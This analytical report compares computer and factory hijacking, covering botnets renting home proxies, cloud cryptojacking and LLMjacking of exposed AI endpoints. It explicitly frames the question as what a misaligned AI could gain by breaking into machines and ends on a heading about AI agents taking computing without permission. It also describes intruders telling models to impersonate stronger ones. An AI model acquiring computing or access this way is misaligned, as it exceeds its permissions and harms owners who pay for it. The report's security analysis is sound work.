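# Hijacking computers compared with hijacking factories

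## What it takes to put someone else's machine to work

Hijacking a machine means making it produce something for an intruder without its owner's consent. Intruders routinely do this to computers. They mine cryptocurrency on other people's servers, relay traffic through other people's home devices, and resell access to AI models that somebody else pays for. Intruders also break into the computers that run factories, but the public record contains almost no case in which someone secretly had a hacked factory make goods for them. This difference matters for industrial security and for what an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend could gain by breaking into machines.

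An intruder who breaks into the server that runs a small shoe retailer's web shop can start a program that performs the calculations a cryptocurrency needs to confirm its transactions. The currency's rules award new coins for this work, which go to an account the intruder chooses. The shop stays open, though it may run a little slower, and the retailer pays for the hosting and electricity. MITRE ATT&CK's *Resource Hijacking* (2019), an entry in the catalogue of intruders' methods published by the American non-profit MITRE, lists coin mining alongside selling a victim's bandwidth, generating text messages for profit and sending spam. Servers and cloud systems are common targets because they have so much computing capacity. According to MITRE ATT&CK, some mining programs also look for rival miners on the same machine and shut them down.

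Suppose the same intruder reaches the controls of a bottling line. The intruder can stop the line, or make it underfill the bottles and cap them badly, and the owner may pay to end the harm. MITRE ATT&CK's *Loss of Productivity and Revenue* gives the example of an Australian beverage company that shut some of its manufacturing sites, partly as a precaution, after an attack with ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). But controlling the line doesn't give the intruder the drink. The line fills the owner's bottles with the owner's drink, the bottles go to the owner's warehouse, and the network can send the intruder only data about the bottling.

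### Hijacking, sabotage, diversion and theft

Hijacking a machine is easy to confuse with sabotage, diversion and theft. Suppose someone enters a print shop at night with a copied key. If she prints a thousand flyers for her own business on the shop's press, she hijacks the press. If she shifts its alignment so that the next day's brochures come out crooked, or pours sand into the rollers, she commits sabotage, which means making a machine stop, break or produce bad output. If she swaps the address label on a finished order waiting for the courier, she commits diversion, which means redirecting goods that already exist. If she carries off a box of paper, she commits ordinary theft.

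Someone who only wants brochures may not care whether she gets them by hijacking or by diversion, but the two require very different things of her. Diversion requires control over the paperwork, not the press.

VERIS, a standard vocabulary for recording security incidents, defines hijacking more broadly than this report does. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group linked to MITRE, words the definition as "assume control over and steal functionality for an illicit purpose" in its mapping of VERIS onto the ATT&CK catalogue. The example there is taking over a phone number to intercept login codes. That produces nothing new, so it falls outside the sense used here, which requires a product or service, such as coins, relayed traffic, answers from an AI model or a pallet of lemonade.

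Sabotage can also earn the attacker money. *Rocking the pocket book* (Krotofil, Isakov and colleagues, 2015), a paper on hacking chemical plants for competition and extortion, sorts attacks on a plant into equipment damage, production damage and compliance violations. In all three, the attacker gets no chemicals, and any income comes out of the owner's loss, for instance as a ransom or as customers who move to a rival.

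### How a computer and a plant take instructions

An ordinary computer is a general-purpose machine, which means that new instructions alone can change what it produces. Its operating system shares the processor, memory and network connection among whatever programs someone starts. A cryptocurrency mining program and a web shop use the processor in much the same way, so switching from one to the other requires new software but no new tools or parts.

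Plants use a different kind of computer, which NIST, the American standards institute, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). "Operational technology" is the engineers' name for systems that monitor or move physical things. The basic unit is the control loop. A sensor measures something, such as the level of liquid in a tank, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, the set point, and works out a correction, which an actuator such as a valve or a motor carries out. Loops repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes. In many factories the controller is a programmable logic controller, or PLC, a small computer that directly runs a machine or a process step. Operators watch the process and change set points on screens called human-machine interfaces. Sensors, controllers, actuators and screens together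 make up an industrial control system.

A PLC is programmable too, and an intruder who reaches it may be able to rewrite its instructions. New instructions don't change the physical machine that the PLC controls. If the PLC drives a capping head, they can make the head turn faster, slower or at the wrong moment, but they can't make it apply labels.

Instructions can change what a bottling line does, but only within the limits of its installed hardware. A process engineer at the Australian winery Yalumba explains in Rockwell Automation's *Bottling made easy at Yalumba* that operators pick a "recipe" for the bottle they want to run, and the control system sends the matching parameters to the drives and limits the filler's speed. Packaging World, a trade magazine, describes a line on which workers select a bottle neck of 28, 33 or 43 millimetres on a panel, and the PLC moves pneumatic cylinders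 along the conveyor to fit. Each cap size, however, has its own hopper and chute, the capping machine carries three sets of chucks (the parts that grip the caps), and the design allows 90 minutes to change cap sizes. An intruder at that panel could choose from only three neck sizes, because the line was fitted with hardware for three.

Newer lines move more of this work into software. KHS, a German manufacturer of filling lines, describes a changeover on one of its most automated products. The line first runs itself empty of bottles and caps, and an operator is signalled to supply new material. The new recipe and the new mould shells, which shape the plastic bottles, are then loaded fully or partly automatically. In the labelling section, according to KHS's *Automated line changeovers for the InnoPET TriBlock*, the operator still swaps the vacuum drum, the brushes and the bottle guides by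 hand, though without tools. Because KHS promotes these lines for their automation, the manual steps it mentions are probably close to the minimum a bottler needs today.

NIST also compares plant systems with office systems point by point, and several of the differences matter to an intruder with a use for the machine:

- Office systems have enough spare resources to take on extra programs. Engineers size a control system for its process, and it may lack the memory even for security software.
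- An office computer can restart without much fuss. A plant's managers often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead, and a momentary stop may be unacceptable.
- Plant equipment typically stays in service for 10 to 15 years, against three to five for office equipment. It often runs custom applications, and a single vendor usually services it.

The gap is narrowing in one respect, because plants have been adopting standard computers, operating systems and network links, partly to allow remote access. NIST warns that this leaves them less isolated than older plants. They are therefore easier to enter, and they contain more ordinary computers to hijack. But an intruder who mines cryptocurrency on a workstation in a bottling hall is using only the computer, not the bottling line.

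### Six questions for every case

The following six questions were written for this report to compare cases that otherwise have little in common, from living-room gadgets to uranium centrifuges. They do not come from any standard or security catalogue.

1. Can the intruder get in? This covers both reaching the machine and giving it commands that take effect. An intruder who can only read a plant's sensors has not got in far enough to make anything.
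2. Can new instructions alone change what the machine makes? For a server the answer is yes, within the limits of its speed and memory. For a bottling line it is yes only among the products for which someone has already fitted the parts.
3. Who supplies the inputs? Mining consumes processor time and electricity, and the owner of a running server is already providing both. Bottling needs drink, caps, labels and plastic blanks, which somebody has to order and load.
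4. How does the output reach the intruder? Coins, text and relayed traffic leave over a network connection. A pallet needs a lorry, a driver and an address.
5. Who would notice? It may be the owner, a utility company, a bank or a worker standing beside the machine, and some of them will notice much sooner than others.
6. Can the intruder repeat the method on many machines? A few cents a day from one device is worth having if the same method works on a hundred thousand of them. Custom applications and unusual equipment make that harder in plants.

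An unfavourable answer does not always rule out a hijacking. An intruder might bribe a worker to load the caps or hire a haulier to collect the pallets. But each such fix involves another person who has to be paid or deceived, and at some point the scheme resembles an ordinary fraud more than a hijacking.

### The claim under test

Victims and investigators have publicly reported almost no cases of covert productive hijacking of physical plants. "Covert" means that the owner does not know about the hijacking while it goes on. "Productive" means that the plant makes goods or does useful physical work for the intruder, rather than stopping or malfunctioning. "Physical plants" are sites that process materials; office printers, 3D printers and household robots are in-between cases and need separate treatment. Such a hijacking may still be possible, and one may have happened without anyone reporting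 it publicly.

The professional catalogues fit the claim. MITRE ATT&CK has a separate list for industrial control systems, with twelve kinds of impact that include damage to property, loss of control, loss of safety, manipulation of what operators see, lost productivity, and theft of operational information such as design documents and schedules. None of the twelve corresponds to resource hijacking. NIST's list of possible plant incidents, which ranges from blocked data and harmful commands to interference with safety systems, also omits it. However, MITRE notes in its introduction that a process can seem to work as expected after an intruder has altered it to serve the intruder's own goal over a longer time. A secret production run would fit that description, but so would slow sabotage.

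The European Space Agency's catalogue entry *Resource Hijacking* (2022) is a counter-example. It states that an attacker can hijack a space vehicle's resources and use them for different purposes. The description is a single general sentence, and the entry has the same identifier as MITRE's entry for ordinary computers, which suggests that the agency adapted it from MITRE's entry rather than from an observed case. A satellite that relays or processes data is also more like a server than a bottling line.

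The *2026 OT Cyber Threat Report* (Ginter, Hale and Walhof, 2026), an annual count of deliberate attacks with physical consequences, lists 57 in the public record for 2025, down from 76 the year before. The first 49 entries, which cover January to mid-October, are mostly halted factories, late deliveries and disrupted transport, and include lost production at the bottlers Refresco and Asahi. None of these entries describes a plant that made goods for an intruder. The closest are two incidents in which intruders put their own recordings into the buttons of pedestrian crossings and broadcast political messages over airport loudspeakers. Those machines produced speech for the intruders, who only had to give them new instructions.

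This evidence is weaker than the number 57 suggests. Ginter and colleagues count an attack only if it had physical consequences such as an outage, damage or injury, so their data would probably leave out a plant that was secretly made to produce a small amount of extra goods for an outsider. The sample is also tiny, as Peterson (2026) points out in *Number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025*, an independent reading of the same data. He notes that 23 of the 57 were ransomware attacks, whose perpetrators make their money from the victim's wish to restart and have no obvious reason to try production.

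Many of the attackers also never reached the industrial equipment. Ginter and colleagues estimate that in earlier years only about 30% of such incidents involved a compromise of the control equipment itself. In the rest, production stopped because the owner shut down as a precaution, an office system failed, or a supplier or customer had trouble. Most public accounts of the 2025 attacks give too little detail to establish that year's share. If the old share still held, about 17 of the 57 attacks would have given an intruder control over industrial equipment. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the Polish national response team's account of sabotage at energy sites in December 2025, likewise notes that publicly reported attacks rarely affect both office systems and physical equipment. With so few known opportunities, the lack of a hijacked plant in one year's data is weak evidence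 about what a determined intruder could do.

However, Ginter works for Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells protective hardware to industrial sites. A public case of criminals secretly making a factory work for them would help sell that hardware, so Waterfall would have a strong reason to feature any case it knew of that met the report's criteria.

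## Home devices rented out by the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets

A botnet is a group of hacked devices that one operator controls remotely. Aisuru and Kimwolf, two botnets behind record-breaking attacks in 2025, consisted mostly of household electronics such as routers, security cameras and TV streaming boxes. Their operators sold attacks on websites and later also rented out the device owners' internet connections to strangers.

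### How the botnets grew

Security researchers first identified Aisuru in August 2024. By October 2025 it had spread to at least 700,000 devices, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), the news site of the journalist Brian Krebs. That month its operators used it to start Kimwolf, a variant for Android devices. Kimwolf could infect devices behind a home router, where people tend to assume they are shielded from the internet. It reached them through companies that were already relaying other people's traffic through those homes and had not blocked access to the rest of the household network.

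By the end of December 2025 the security start-up Synthient was tracking about two million Kimwolf devices. Two-thirds were Android TV boxes, which KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes as no-name products selling for $40 to $400, often advertised as a way to watch subscription channels for free. All counts of the botnet are rough, because home internet addresses change and people switch their boxes off at night. The Chinese security firm XLab saw 2.7 million addresses but estimated that there were at least 1.8 million devices. The US Justice Department later gave the figure as "over a million" in a statement reprinted in Alaska Native News' *Canadian man arrested by international authorities, charged with administrating KimWolf DDoS botnet*.

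KrebsOnSecurity (2026) cited XLab's evidence that the same people had distributed both botnets. Six days earlier, Krebs had thought that different groups ran them.

### Attacks for sale

The operators first sold distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which thousands or millions of devices send junk requests to one target at once, until it can no longer answer its real visitors. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* puts the largest attacks by Aisuru, Kimwolf and two smaller botnets at about 30 terabits (trillion bits) a second. A secondary account, The Daily Perspective's *US seizes command centres for four massive botnets controlling 3 million devices* (2026), gives the record as 31.4 terabits a second, set in November 2025. If two million devices shared a 30-terabit attack equally, each would send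 only 15 megabits a second, which many home connections can manage.

According to the Justice Department, the operators sold access to other criminals "as a service", and some attackers demanded extortion payments from their targets. Such an attack is both hijacking and sabotage, because the customer hijacks a television box to produce traffic they have paid for, and that traffic sabotages somebody else's website.

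Court documents allege that Aisuru issued more than 200,000 attack commands and Kimwolf more than 25,000. Averaged over the months each botnet was known to be running before March 2026, that is roughly 10,000 a month for Aisuru and 5,000 for Kimwolf, although Kimwolf had nearly three times as many devices. The difference is consistent with Kimwolf earning more of its income from sources other than attacks, but it isn't proof, because one command can start a small attack or a huge one.

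### Renting out a home address

In the autumn of 2025, Aisuru's operators changed their software to make it easier to rent infected devices to residential proxy services. A residential proxy is a home device that relays other people's traffic, so that the traffic seems to come from that home. A customer sends a request for a web page to the proxy company, which passes it to software on, say, a television box in São Paulo. The box requests the page from the website and sends it back to the customer along the same route.

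People who rent these devices are paying for the household's IP address. A data centre could relay the same traffic, but a website can block a data centre's addresses without losing many real visitors. Blocking a home address may shut out a real person, or several, since an internet provider's subscribers often share one. The operators could therefore sell access to cheap television boxes, whose low processing power would matter far more for mining cryptocurrency.

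Relaying traffic is a productive use of the box rather than sabotage, and the operator has a good reason to keep the box working, because a broken one can't relay traffic.

Synthient saw key figures in Kimwolf making money from app installations, proxy bandwidth and attacks. Proxy companies pay app developers a commission to bundle relay software with their apps, on the understanding that users agree to it. A botnet operator can collect the same commission by forcing an infected device to install the software. Kimwolf's sellers also offered bandwidth to proxy companies for cash upfront, and Synthient believes this money helped pay for the botnet's early development.

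Maskify, one seller of Kimwolf connections, charged 30 cents per gigabyte, which Synthient said was far below any other provider's price. Nobody has published the operators' accounts, but at that price, two million devices that each relayed 10 gigabytes a month would bring in $3 each per month, or $6 million in total. Actual income was probably much lower, because it is unlikely that every device relayed that much or that the operators kept the whole price.

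### Who rented the connections

Proxies have lawful uses, such as comparing shop prices in different countries, but most of the traffic that researchers saw passing through Kimwolf devices consisted of fake clicks on advertisements, attempts to break into accounts, and scraping (the mass copying of websites' content). After Synthient connected to one relay program found on Kimwolf devices, it observed a surge of attempts to log in to email servers and popular websites with stolen passwords.

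Some of the scraping supplies data for training AI models. Riley Kilmer, co-founder of the proxy-tracking company Spur, told KrebsOnSecurity that scrapers use home addresses when a site restricts access to its content, such as by putting it behind a login page. The best evidence connecting this trade to Aisuru comes from Benjamin Brundage, the founder of Synthient, who found a proxy seller advertising cheap, plentiful bandwidth to scraping companies. The seller's addresses matched one-to-one with addresses he had already traced to Aisuru. KrebsOnSecurity does not identify any AI company that bought the resulting data, or show that any buyer knew how it was obtained. With several resellers between the infected device and the final customer, a buyer might well not know that the scraper had used hijacked devices.

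Spies also rent these devices. TechRadar's *Google takes the fight to IPIDEA and removes millions of devices* reports that Google counted more than 550 groups of hackers using the Chinese proxy network IPIDEA in a single week, some of them with links to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Kimwolf spread mainly through IPIDEA. The company denied any association with Aisuru and told Brundage that it had fixed the weakness.

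### Why rental is the steadier business

An attack draws attention to the botnet behind it. The target notices at once, and the infected homes' internet providers may notice too. Netscout, a network security company, described attack traffic of more than 1.5 terabits a second leaving customers' homes, which disrupted broadband service and made some of the providers' equipment fail. By October 2025, some of the world's largest providers were sharing lists of the servers that controlled Aisuru. Attacks on US Department of Defense internet addresses also brought the department's criminal investigators into the case.

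Rented connections carry smaller amounts of traffic to many destinations, and scrapers and advertising fraudsters need them every day. The legal proxy market also helps the rental business, because hijacked connections can be mixed in with connections whose owners agreed to share them. The proxy provider NetNut, for example, belonged to Alarum Technologies, a Nasdaq-listed company. In June 2026, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that three security firms had linked NetNut to Popa, a botnet that had been relaying traffic through millions of television boxes for four years. SocksEscort, a service that ran on infected routers, had offered about 369,000 addresses since the summer of 2020, according to The Hacker News' *SocksEscort Proxy Botnet* (2026). Aisuru lasted about 19 months from its discovery to the seizure of its servers.

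The comparison is loose because Aisuru's operators did both kinds of business, and researchers might have noticed Aisuru early for other reasons. Renting out devices can also draw police action. The FBI seized hundreds of NetNut's web domains in July 2026, and KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that Alarum's share price fell by about two-thirds within a week. Alarum said it was cooperating with the investigation.

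### Why owners rarely notice

An infected television box still plays television. The relayed traffic uses the household's own internet connection, usually at a flat rate, so the bill may not rise. Ten gigabytes a month is about as much data as a few hours of high-definition video, and averages roughly one five-hundredth of the 15 megabits a second in the attack example above.

An owner who became suspicious would have trouble confirming the suspicion. Krebs points out that most people lack both the tools and the knowledge to inspect their home network's traffic, and that after inspecting it, they would still have to work out which device and which app were responsible. Even a visitor's phone can expose a home if it carries relay software and joins the Wi-Fi for a few days.

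Some television boxes were infected before they were sold. In November 2026, Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes, and Google blamed the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong for building in the malware. Help Net Security's *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* (2026) explains that the malware reinstalls itself after a restart, so deleting the app does not remove it, and that it erases the records of what the user agreed to.

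Consent is harder to judge in other cases. Spur found relay software in 42% of the apps available for LG's smart televisions and in more than a quarter of those for Samsung's. An owner who accepted the terms, even without reading them, has arguably agreed to this use of the television, and in that case nobody has hijacked it. A proxy company may also be misled about consent. Google said that XCPE devices downloaded, among other programs, relay software from Honeygain, a service developed by the Lithuanian company Oxylabs. Oxylabs replied that a supplier had faked the signals of users' consent, and that this supplier provided less than 1% of its addresses.

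The botnets were much easier to see from outside the home. In autumn 2025, millions of Kimwolf devices looked up their control servers so often that one of the botnet's domains rose above Google's and Apple's in a public ranking of the most requested domains, published by the internet company Cloudflare. Each device made only a few small requests, so its owner could not have seen the pattern.

### Takedowns and new versions

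Authorities and companies usually fight a botnet by seizing or blocking the servers that send its commands. The infected devices then stop receiving commands, but they remain in people's homes with the same weaknesses. Brundage watched Kimwolf recover from one such effort in late 2025, growing from almost nothing to two million devices within a couple of days. The network company Lumen cut off more than 550 of the two botnets' control servers over four months, according to FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells protection against attacks.

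Closing Kimwolf's route into homes did more lasting damage to the botnet. Synthient warned 11 proxy companies about the weakness in December 2025 and published its findings on 2 January 2026. Dozens of providers then fixed their networks, which helped break Kimwolf into much smaller pieces, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). But other botnets soon copied its method and competed for the same devices.

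On 19 March 2026 the United States, Germany and Canada acted together against Aisuru, Kimwolf and two rival botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. By then the four had infected more than three million devices. US investigators seized domains and virtual servers, while German and Canadian police targeted suspected operators. In May, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man from Ottawa whom US prosecutors accuse of running Kimwolf. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that he faces charges in both countries and up to ten years in prison if a US court convicts him.

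In August 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that a new version of Kimwolf had been running since February, a month before the seizures. The devices it infects find their control server through a directory stored on a blockchain, so there is no company that a court could order to delete the entry. Clubic's *Boîtiers Android TV*, a French account of the findings, adds that Unit 42 could not tell whether the original operators or imitators were behind the new version. Clubic doesn't give its size, so it is unclear how much of its former strength Kimwolf has regained.

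The wider attack business has also survived. Woollacott (2026) reports in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* that police action has had some effect and the number of attacks may be falling, but that very large botnets and hijacked cloud servers have made attacks more intense.

Google disrupted the IPIDEA proxy network in January 2026, but IPIDEA kept serving its customers by buying capacity from competitors and reselling it. Google concluded that it would have to act against several connected providers at once. That may work better than seizing one botnet's servers, because it reduces how much the next operator can earn from a hijacked connection.

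The intruder had the advantage on almost all of the six questions. Getting in was easy because many of the boxes had no protection and some came with malware already installed. Turning a box into a relay took only new instructions. The owner supplied the electricity and the internet connection, which also carried the output. Owners seldom noticed, though internet providers and researchers did. The same method worked on millions of similar devices.

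## Cloud servers used to mine cryptocurrency and run AI models

A hijacked television box earns money mainly because it has a home internet address. A hijacked server earns money because of its processor. Many companies rent servers from cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which usually charge by the hour and let customers start extra machines within minutes. An intruder who gets into a customer's account can run programs on those servers, and sometimes start new ones, at the customer's expense. The long-established use is cryptojacking, which means mining cryptocurrency on computers whose owners have not agreed to it. Since 2024, security companies have also reported LLMjacking, which means using or reselling access to AI models that a victim pays for or hosts. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants.)

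Most of the evidence on hijacking cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency or run AI models comes from companies that sell protection against it. These companies see a lot of intrusions, but large damage figures also help them find customers. A US criminal case and several university studies provide partial checks on their claims.

### TeamTNT and the cost of a coin

TeamTNT began mining cryptocurrency on other people's cloud servers in late 2019. *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022), an analysis for the cloud security company Sysdig, found very little evidence that the "team" was more than one person, probably a German man. He called himself Hildegard, joked about security companies on Twitter and openly claimed responsibility for his attacks. His programs searched the whole internet for poorly protected servers, and his most notorious campaign allegedly took over more than 10,000 systems,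 which he managed from a custom dashboard.

Cryptocurrency miners around the world compete to confirm transactions and earn new coins. Most join a pool, which divides the work among its members and pays each for the calculations they contribute.

TeamTNT mined Monero, a currency designed to hide who pays whom. Monero also suits hijacked cloud servers because ordinary processors can mine it. Other coins would earn more, but mining them takes graphics chips, which most cloud servers lack.

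Lang traced about 40 coins to ten of TeamTNT's wallets. At April 2022 prices they were worth a little over $8,100, or about $200 each. To estimate the cost to the victims, Sysdig ran tests on AWS servers of many sizes and found that mining one coin took about $11,000 of server time. Sysdig puts the total at $430,000 rather than $440,000, probably because there were slightly fewer than 40 coins. By this estimate, victims were billed about $53 for every $1 TeamTNT earned.

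The $430,000 is an estimate rather than a total of actual bills. A server rented by the hour usually costs the same whether it is idle or busy, so when TeamTNT used spare capacity on a server that was already running, the owner may have paid little extra. TeamTNT probably also had wallets that Lang did not find. Including them would raise both totals but leave the ratio roughly unchanged, because it depends on the prices of coins and servers. If Monero had been worth twice as much, the estimated cost per dollar mined would have been about $27.

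Someone who paid AWS to mine Monero would have lost about $10,800 on each coin. TeamTNT paid nothing for the servers, so almost all of the $200 each coin was worth was profit, however much computing it wasted. It mainly had to find and break into servers, and it had automated most of that work. If the 10,000 systems had produced all 40 coins, each system would have earned about 81 cents on average. That would be too little to justify breaking into a server by hand, but a program that has already broken into thousands can try another with almost no extra work.

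Mining also draws less attention than ransomware. A ransomware gang has to reveal itself to get paid, and attracts the police if it hits a hospital. A mining pool pays the miner, who never has to deal with the victim. Sysdig's *2022 Cloud-Native Threat Report* (2022) calls cryptojacking "low risk, high reward", although $8,100 is modest for more than two years of activity.

### A court case with a much lower ratio

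Court records give a very different figure for the cost of stolen mining. In August 2025 a federal judge in Brooklyn sentenced Charles Parks, a self-styled crypto influencer from Nebraska, to a year and a day in prison. Between January and August 2021 he obtained more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud providers and used it to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York (*Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*). SecurityWeek's report on the indictment puts the amount he mined at over $970,000, so the providers lost about $3.60 for each dollar he gained.

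Parks opened accounts under various names and company affiliations, persuaded the providers to grant him more capacity, and left the bills unpaid. This is closer to fraud than to TeamTNT's intrusions, since he did not break into anyone's account, but the calculations are the same once the miner is running. His ratio was probably lower because he could order the machines he wanted, whereas TeamTNT had to use whatever it found. He mined Ether and Litecoin as well as Monero, at 2021 prices. Sysdig's 53 to 1 is therefore best read as an estimate for one coin on ordinary servers in early 2022, and other mining thefts may waste much less.

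### How common cryptojacking is

The best academic estimate of illicit mining, now old, comes from *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana, 2019), which analysed about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019, including 1.2 million malicious miners. By following payments from mining pools to the wallets named in the samples, the study linked more than 4.4% of Monero to illicit mining. Some campaigns had earned millions of dollars, so TeamTNT is a small case. It is well documented partly because its Hildegard malware communicated so much.

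More recent figures are less precise. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike saw a 171% increase in cloud-focused crime for profit in the year to June 2026. Criminals still wanted mining capacity, but they also wanted passwords, AI model access and digital money. The percentage covers all of these together, so it doesn't show whether mining itself has become more common. Any count of detected cases is also likely to be too low, because cryptojacking often goes unnoticed for long periods, according to *STRIKE* (2026), an academic classification of cybercrime.

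Miners have also started to target AI servers. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four honeypots, or decoy systems, between June and September 2026. They imitated Ollama, a popular program for running AI models on one's own computer. Some intruders ignored the supposed model and tried to install mining software.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

Other intruders want to use the AI models themselves. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a business that resold access to other people's AI systems. Cohen and Fogel work for Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, and observed the operation through honeypots in December 2025 and January 2026.

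The operation depended on exposed AI endpoints, which are network addresses where a model accepts outside requests without checking who sent them. Automated programs scanned the internet for these endpoints. On average, two to eight hours after a scan, computers linked to the reseller tested which models each endpoint offered and how good the answers were. A website then sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the official price. It advertised on the chat services Discord and Telegram and accepted cryptocurrency and PayPal. The site was still open when Cohen and Fogel published their findings on 28 January 2026.

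Pillar recorded 35,000 "attack sessions" and reported an average of 972 a day, which implies a period of 36 days. A longer version of Cohen and Fogel's report gives the same average but a period of 40 days, which would make the average 875. The honeypots may have been offline for a few days, or someone may have rounded 36 up to 40. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* also gives 972 but spreads the sessions over two months, which would make the average about 565. The total is safer to use than the daily average.

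The longer version attributes the sessions to several groups, although Hackread's account gives the impression that they all came from the resale operation. By late January, a separate campaign looking for ways into companies' internal files and databases was producing 60% of the traffic, leaving at most 40% for the resale operation.

A session on a honeypot is also an attempt rather than a theft. In the university study by Elzer and colleagues, four honeypots received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses in 84 days, and one address sent more than a fifth of the requests. Nearly 80% of the requests were only for the server's software version or list of models. Of the 56,063 requests meant to make a model do something, more than half were simple arithmetic, such as seven times eight, which a visitor can use to check that a model is really answering.

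If Pillar's honeypots attracted similar visitors, most of the 35,000 sessions were probably searches and tests. But Elzer and colleagues' honeypots had no AI model and could give only simple prepared answers. Anyone who wanted a model to do work would soon have left, so the study can't show how much work thieves get from real servers.

### How many AI servers are exposed

Sysdig and other security companies cite about 175,000 exposed Ollama servers as the supply available to thieves. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet daily for a year and found far fewer at any one time, with 13,254 servers answering on an average day and 16,059 on the last day, in February 2026. Over the year they saw 152,137 different addresses, about a quarter of them on only one day. The 175,000 figure is close to this yearly total, so it may also include many servers that had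 already disappeared.

Thirteen thousand servers are still plenty for one reseller, and the number grew by 53% during the year. Ollama has no password protection unless the owner adds it, and some common setups make the server reachable from the internet. An intruder may therefore only need to find the server and send it a question.

### What stolen computing can now produce

A mining program produces only cryptocurrency, which the thief has to sell. An AI model can write a letter, translate a contract or find an error in a computer program, and the thief can use the output directly or sell access to the model.

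An owner's intended purpose for a model does little to restrict how others use it. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a project that turned the restaurant chain Chipotle's support chatbot into a programming assistant. Nobody had to change the chatbot's hardware, because the model behind it could already write code.

An intruder may also be able to replace the model. Elzer and colleagues recorded about 1,500 requests for their honeypots to download real, named models, a third of which were versions with safety restrictions removed. Downloading a new model takes minutes and needs nobody on site, whereas changing the bottle shape on a filling line means fitting new moulds.

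Reselling stolen AI access also appears to waste much less of the victim's money than mining on stolen servers. If a thief resells $100 of AI use at Bizarre Bazaar's discount of 40% to 60%, the thief takes in $40 to $60. The victim therefore pays $1.67 to $2.50 for each dollar the thief earns, compared with $53 for TeamTNT. A Monero coin sells for the same price however it was mined, so a thief mining on a victim's AWS account earns no more per coin than miners whose costs are much lower than the victim's. A reseller of AI access competes with the official price, which is what the victim pays.

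This calculation assumes that the thief finds buyers for everything and that the victim pays per use. It does not apply to a server that the owner runs in-house, where extra questions mainly use electricity and slow down the owner's work. Nobody has published Bizarre Bazaar's sales, so its profit is unknown.

The buyers may have lawful uses in mind. AI companies block some countries for legal and security reasons, and their prices are too high for many small users. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of sellers who misstate which model they provide, argues that these restrictions and prices created a shadow market in discounted access. Researchers in China, for example, publish at major AI conferences but cannot officially use some of the leading models.

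Buyers offered a discount of 40% to 60% may also get a less capable model than they paid for. Visitors to Elzer and colleagues' honeypots sent 172 instructions telling the supposed model to pretend to be one of two more capable models. The study gives no motive, but a reseller could use such an instruction to pass off a cheap model as an expensive one.

Hou and colleagues found 513 publicly available software projects, 93% of them created in 2026, that let other programs use the free access offered by AI websites and apps. Of the 62 AI services whose terms the researchers could check, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved. Many of these projects can run on accounts that somebody opened legitimately, so they often violate a contract without anyone hacking a computer. But they do show that many people want AI answers without paying the official price.

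Stolen AI access can also help with further intrusions. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Sysdig observed someone using an exposed AI server to make the decisions in an automated attack tool. The tool was still in development and had been aimed only at private systems set up for practice.

### How owners find out

An unexpectedly high bill is often a cloud customer's clearest warning of a hijacking. Unlike a household with a flat-rate internet connection, a company that pays for AI by use is charged for every answer a thief obtains. In *LLMjacking*, another Sysdig analysis, Morin (2026) therefore advises companies to have both finance and security staff investigate unexplained jumps in AI use or cloud spending.

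Sysdig's often-repeated figure of $46,000 a day is a modelled worst case from 2024 for a single theft, and no victim is known to have received that bill. Security Boulevard's *Sysdig Predicts Global Cyberattacks Costs Will Exceed $100B in 2025* (2024) reports an actual incident that led to a $30,000 bill in three hours. At that rate the cost would pass $46,000 in less than five hours, so the modelled case may not be the upper limit. Both figures come from Sysdig, however. If the incident happened as reported, the customer would have needed an automatic spending alert to stop it, because a monthly bill would have arrived far too late.

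The cloud provider sometimes notices the misuse first. In the Parks case, unusual usage and unpaid balances led the providers to ask questions. Parks told one of them he was building an online training company for 10,000 simultaneous students, and kept mining.

High processor load is another sign of hijacking. Mining keeps a processor busy for as long as it runs, which slows the owner's programs and, according to *STRIKE*, shortens the life of the hardware. The extra load is easiest to notice on a server that is normally quiet. On a busy server, an intruder's use of part of the capacity may look like a rise in customer demand. Unauthorized AI use is even harder to detect from load, because an intruder's queries create the same kind of work as the owner's.

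Network traffic can expose a miner because the miner has to stay in contact with its pool, and defenders keep lists of known pools. TeamTNT later sent this traffic through its own server, which made the pool harder to recognise. Someone using a stolen AI model sends and receives mostly text, so the amount of data may be small. But requests from unfamiliar addresses, or at hours when the staff are asleep, should stand out to anyone who checks the records.

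Many owners of exposed AI servers probably don't check whether strangers are using them. Owners aren't billed for each answer, and Clark points out that a server strangers can use freely is likely one its owner isn't watching. An owner who did look would see a busier machine but little to show what the stranger was using it for. Xu and colleagues found similar signs of neglect. For each of five known security flaws, owners installed the corrected version on fewer than 3% of the affected servers while these stayed at the same address. About one in ten addresses in the study answered on at least 90 days of the year.

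## AI agents that took computing without permission

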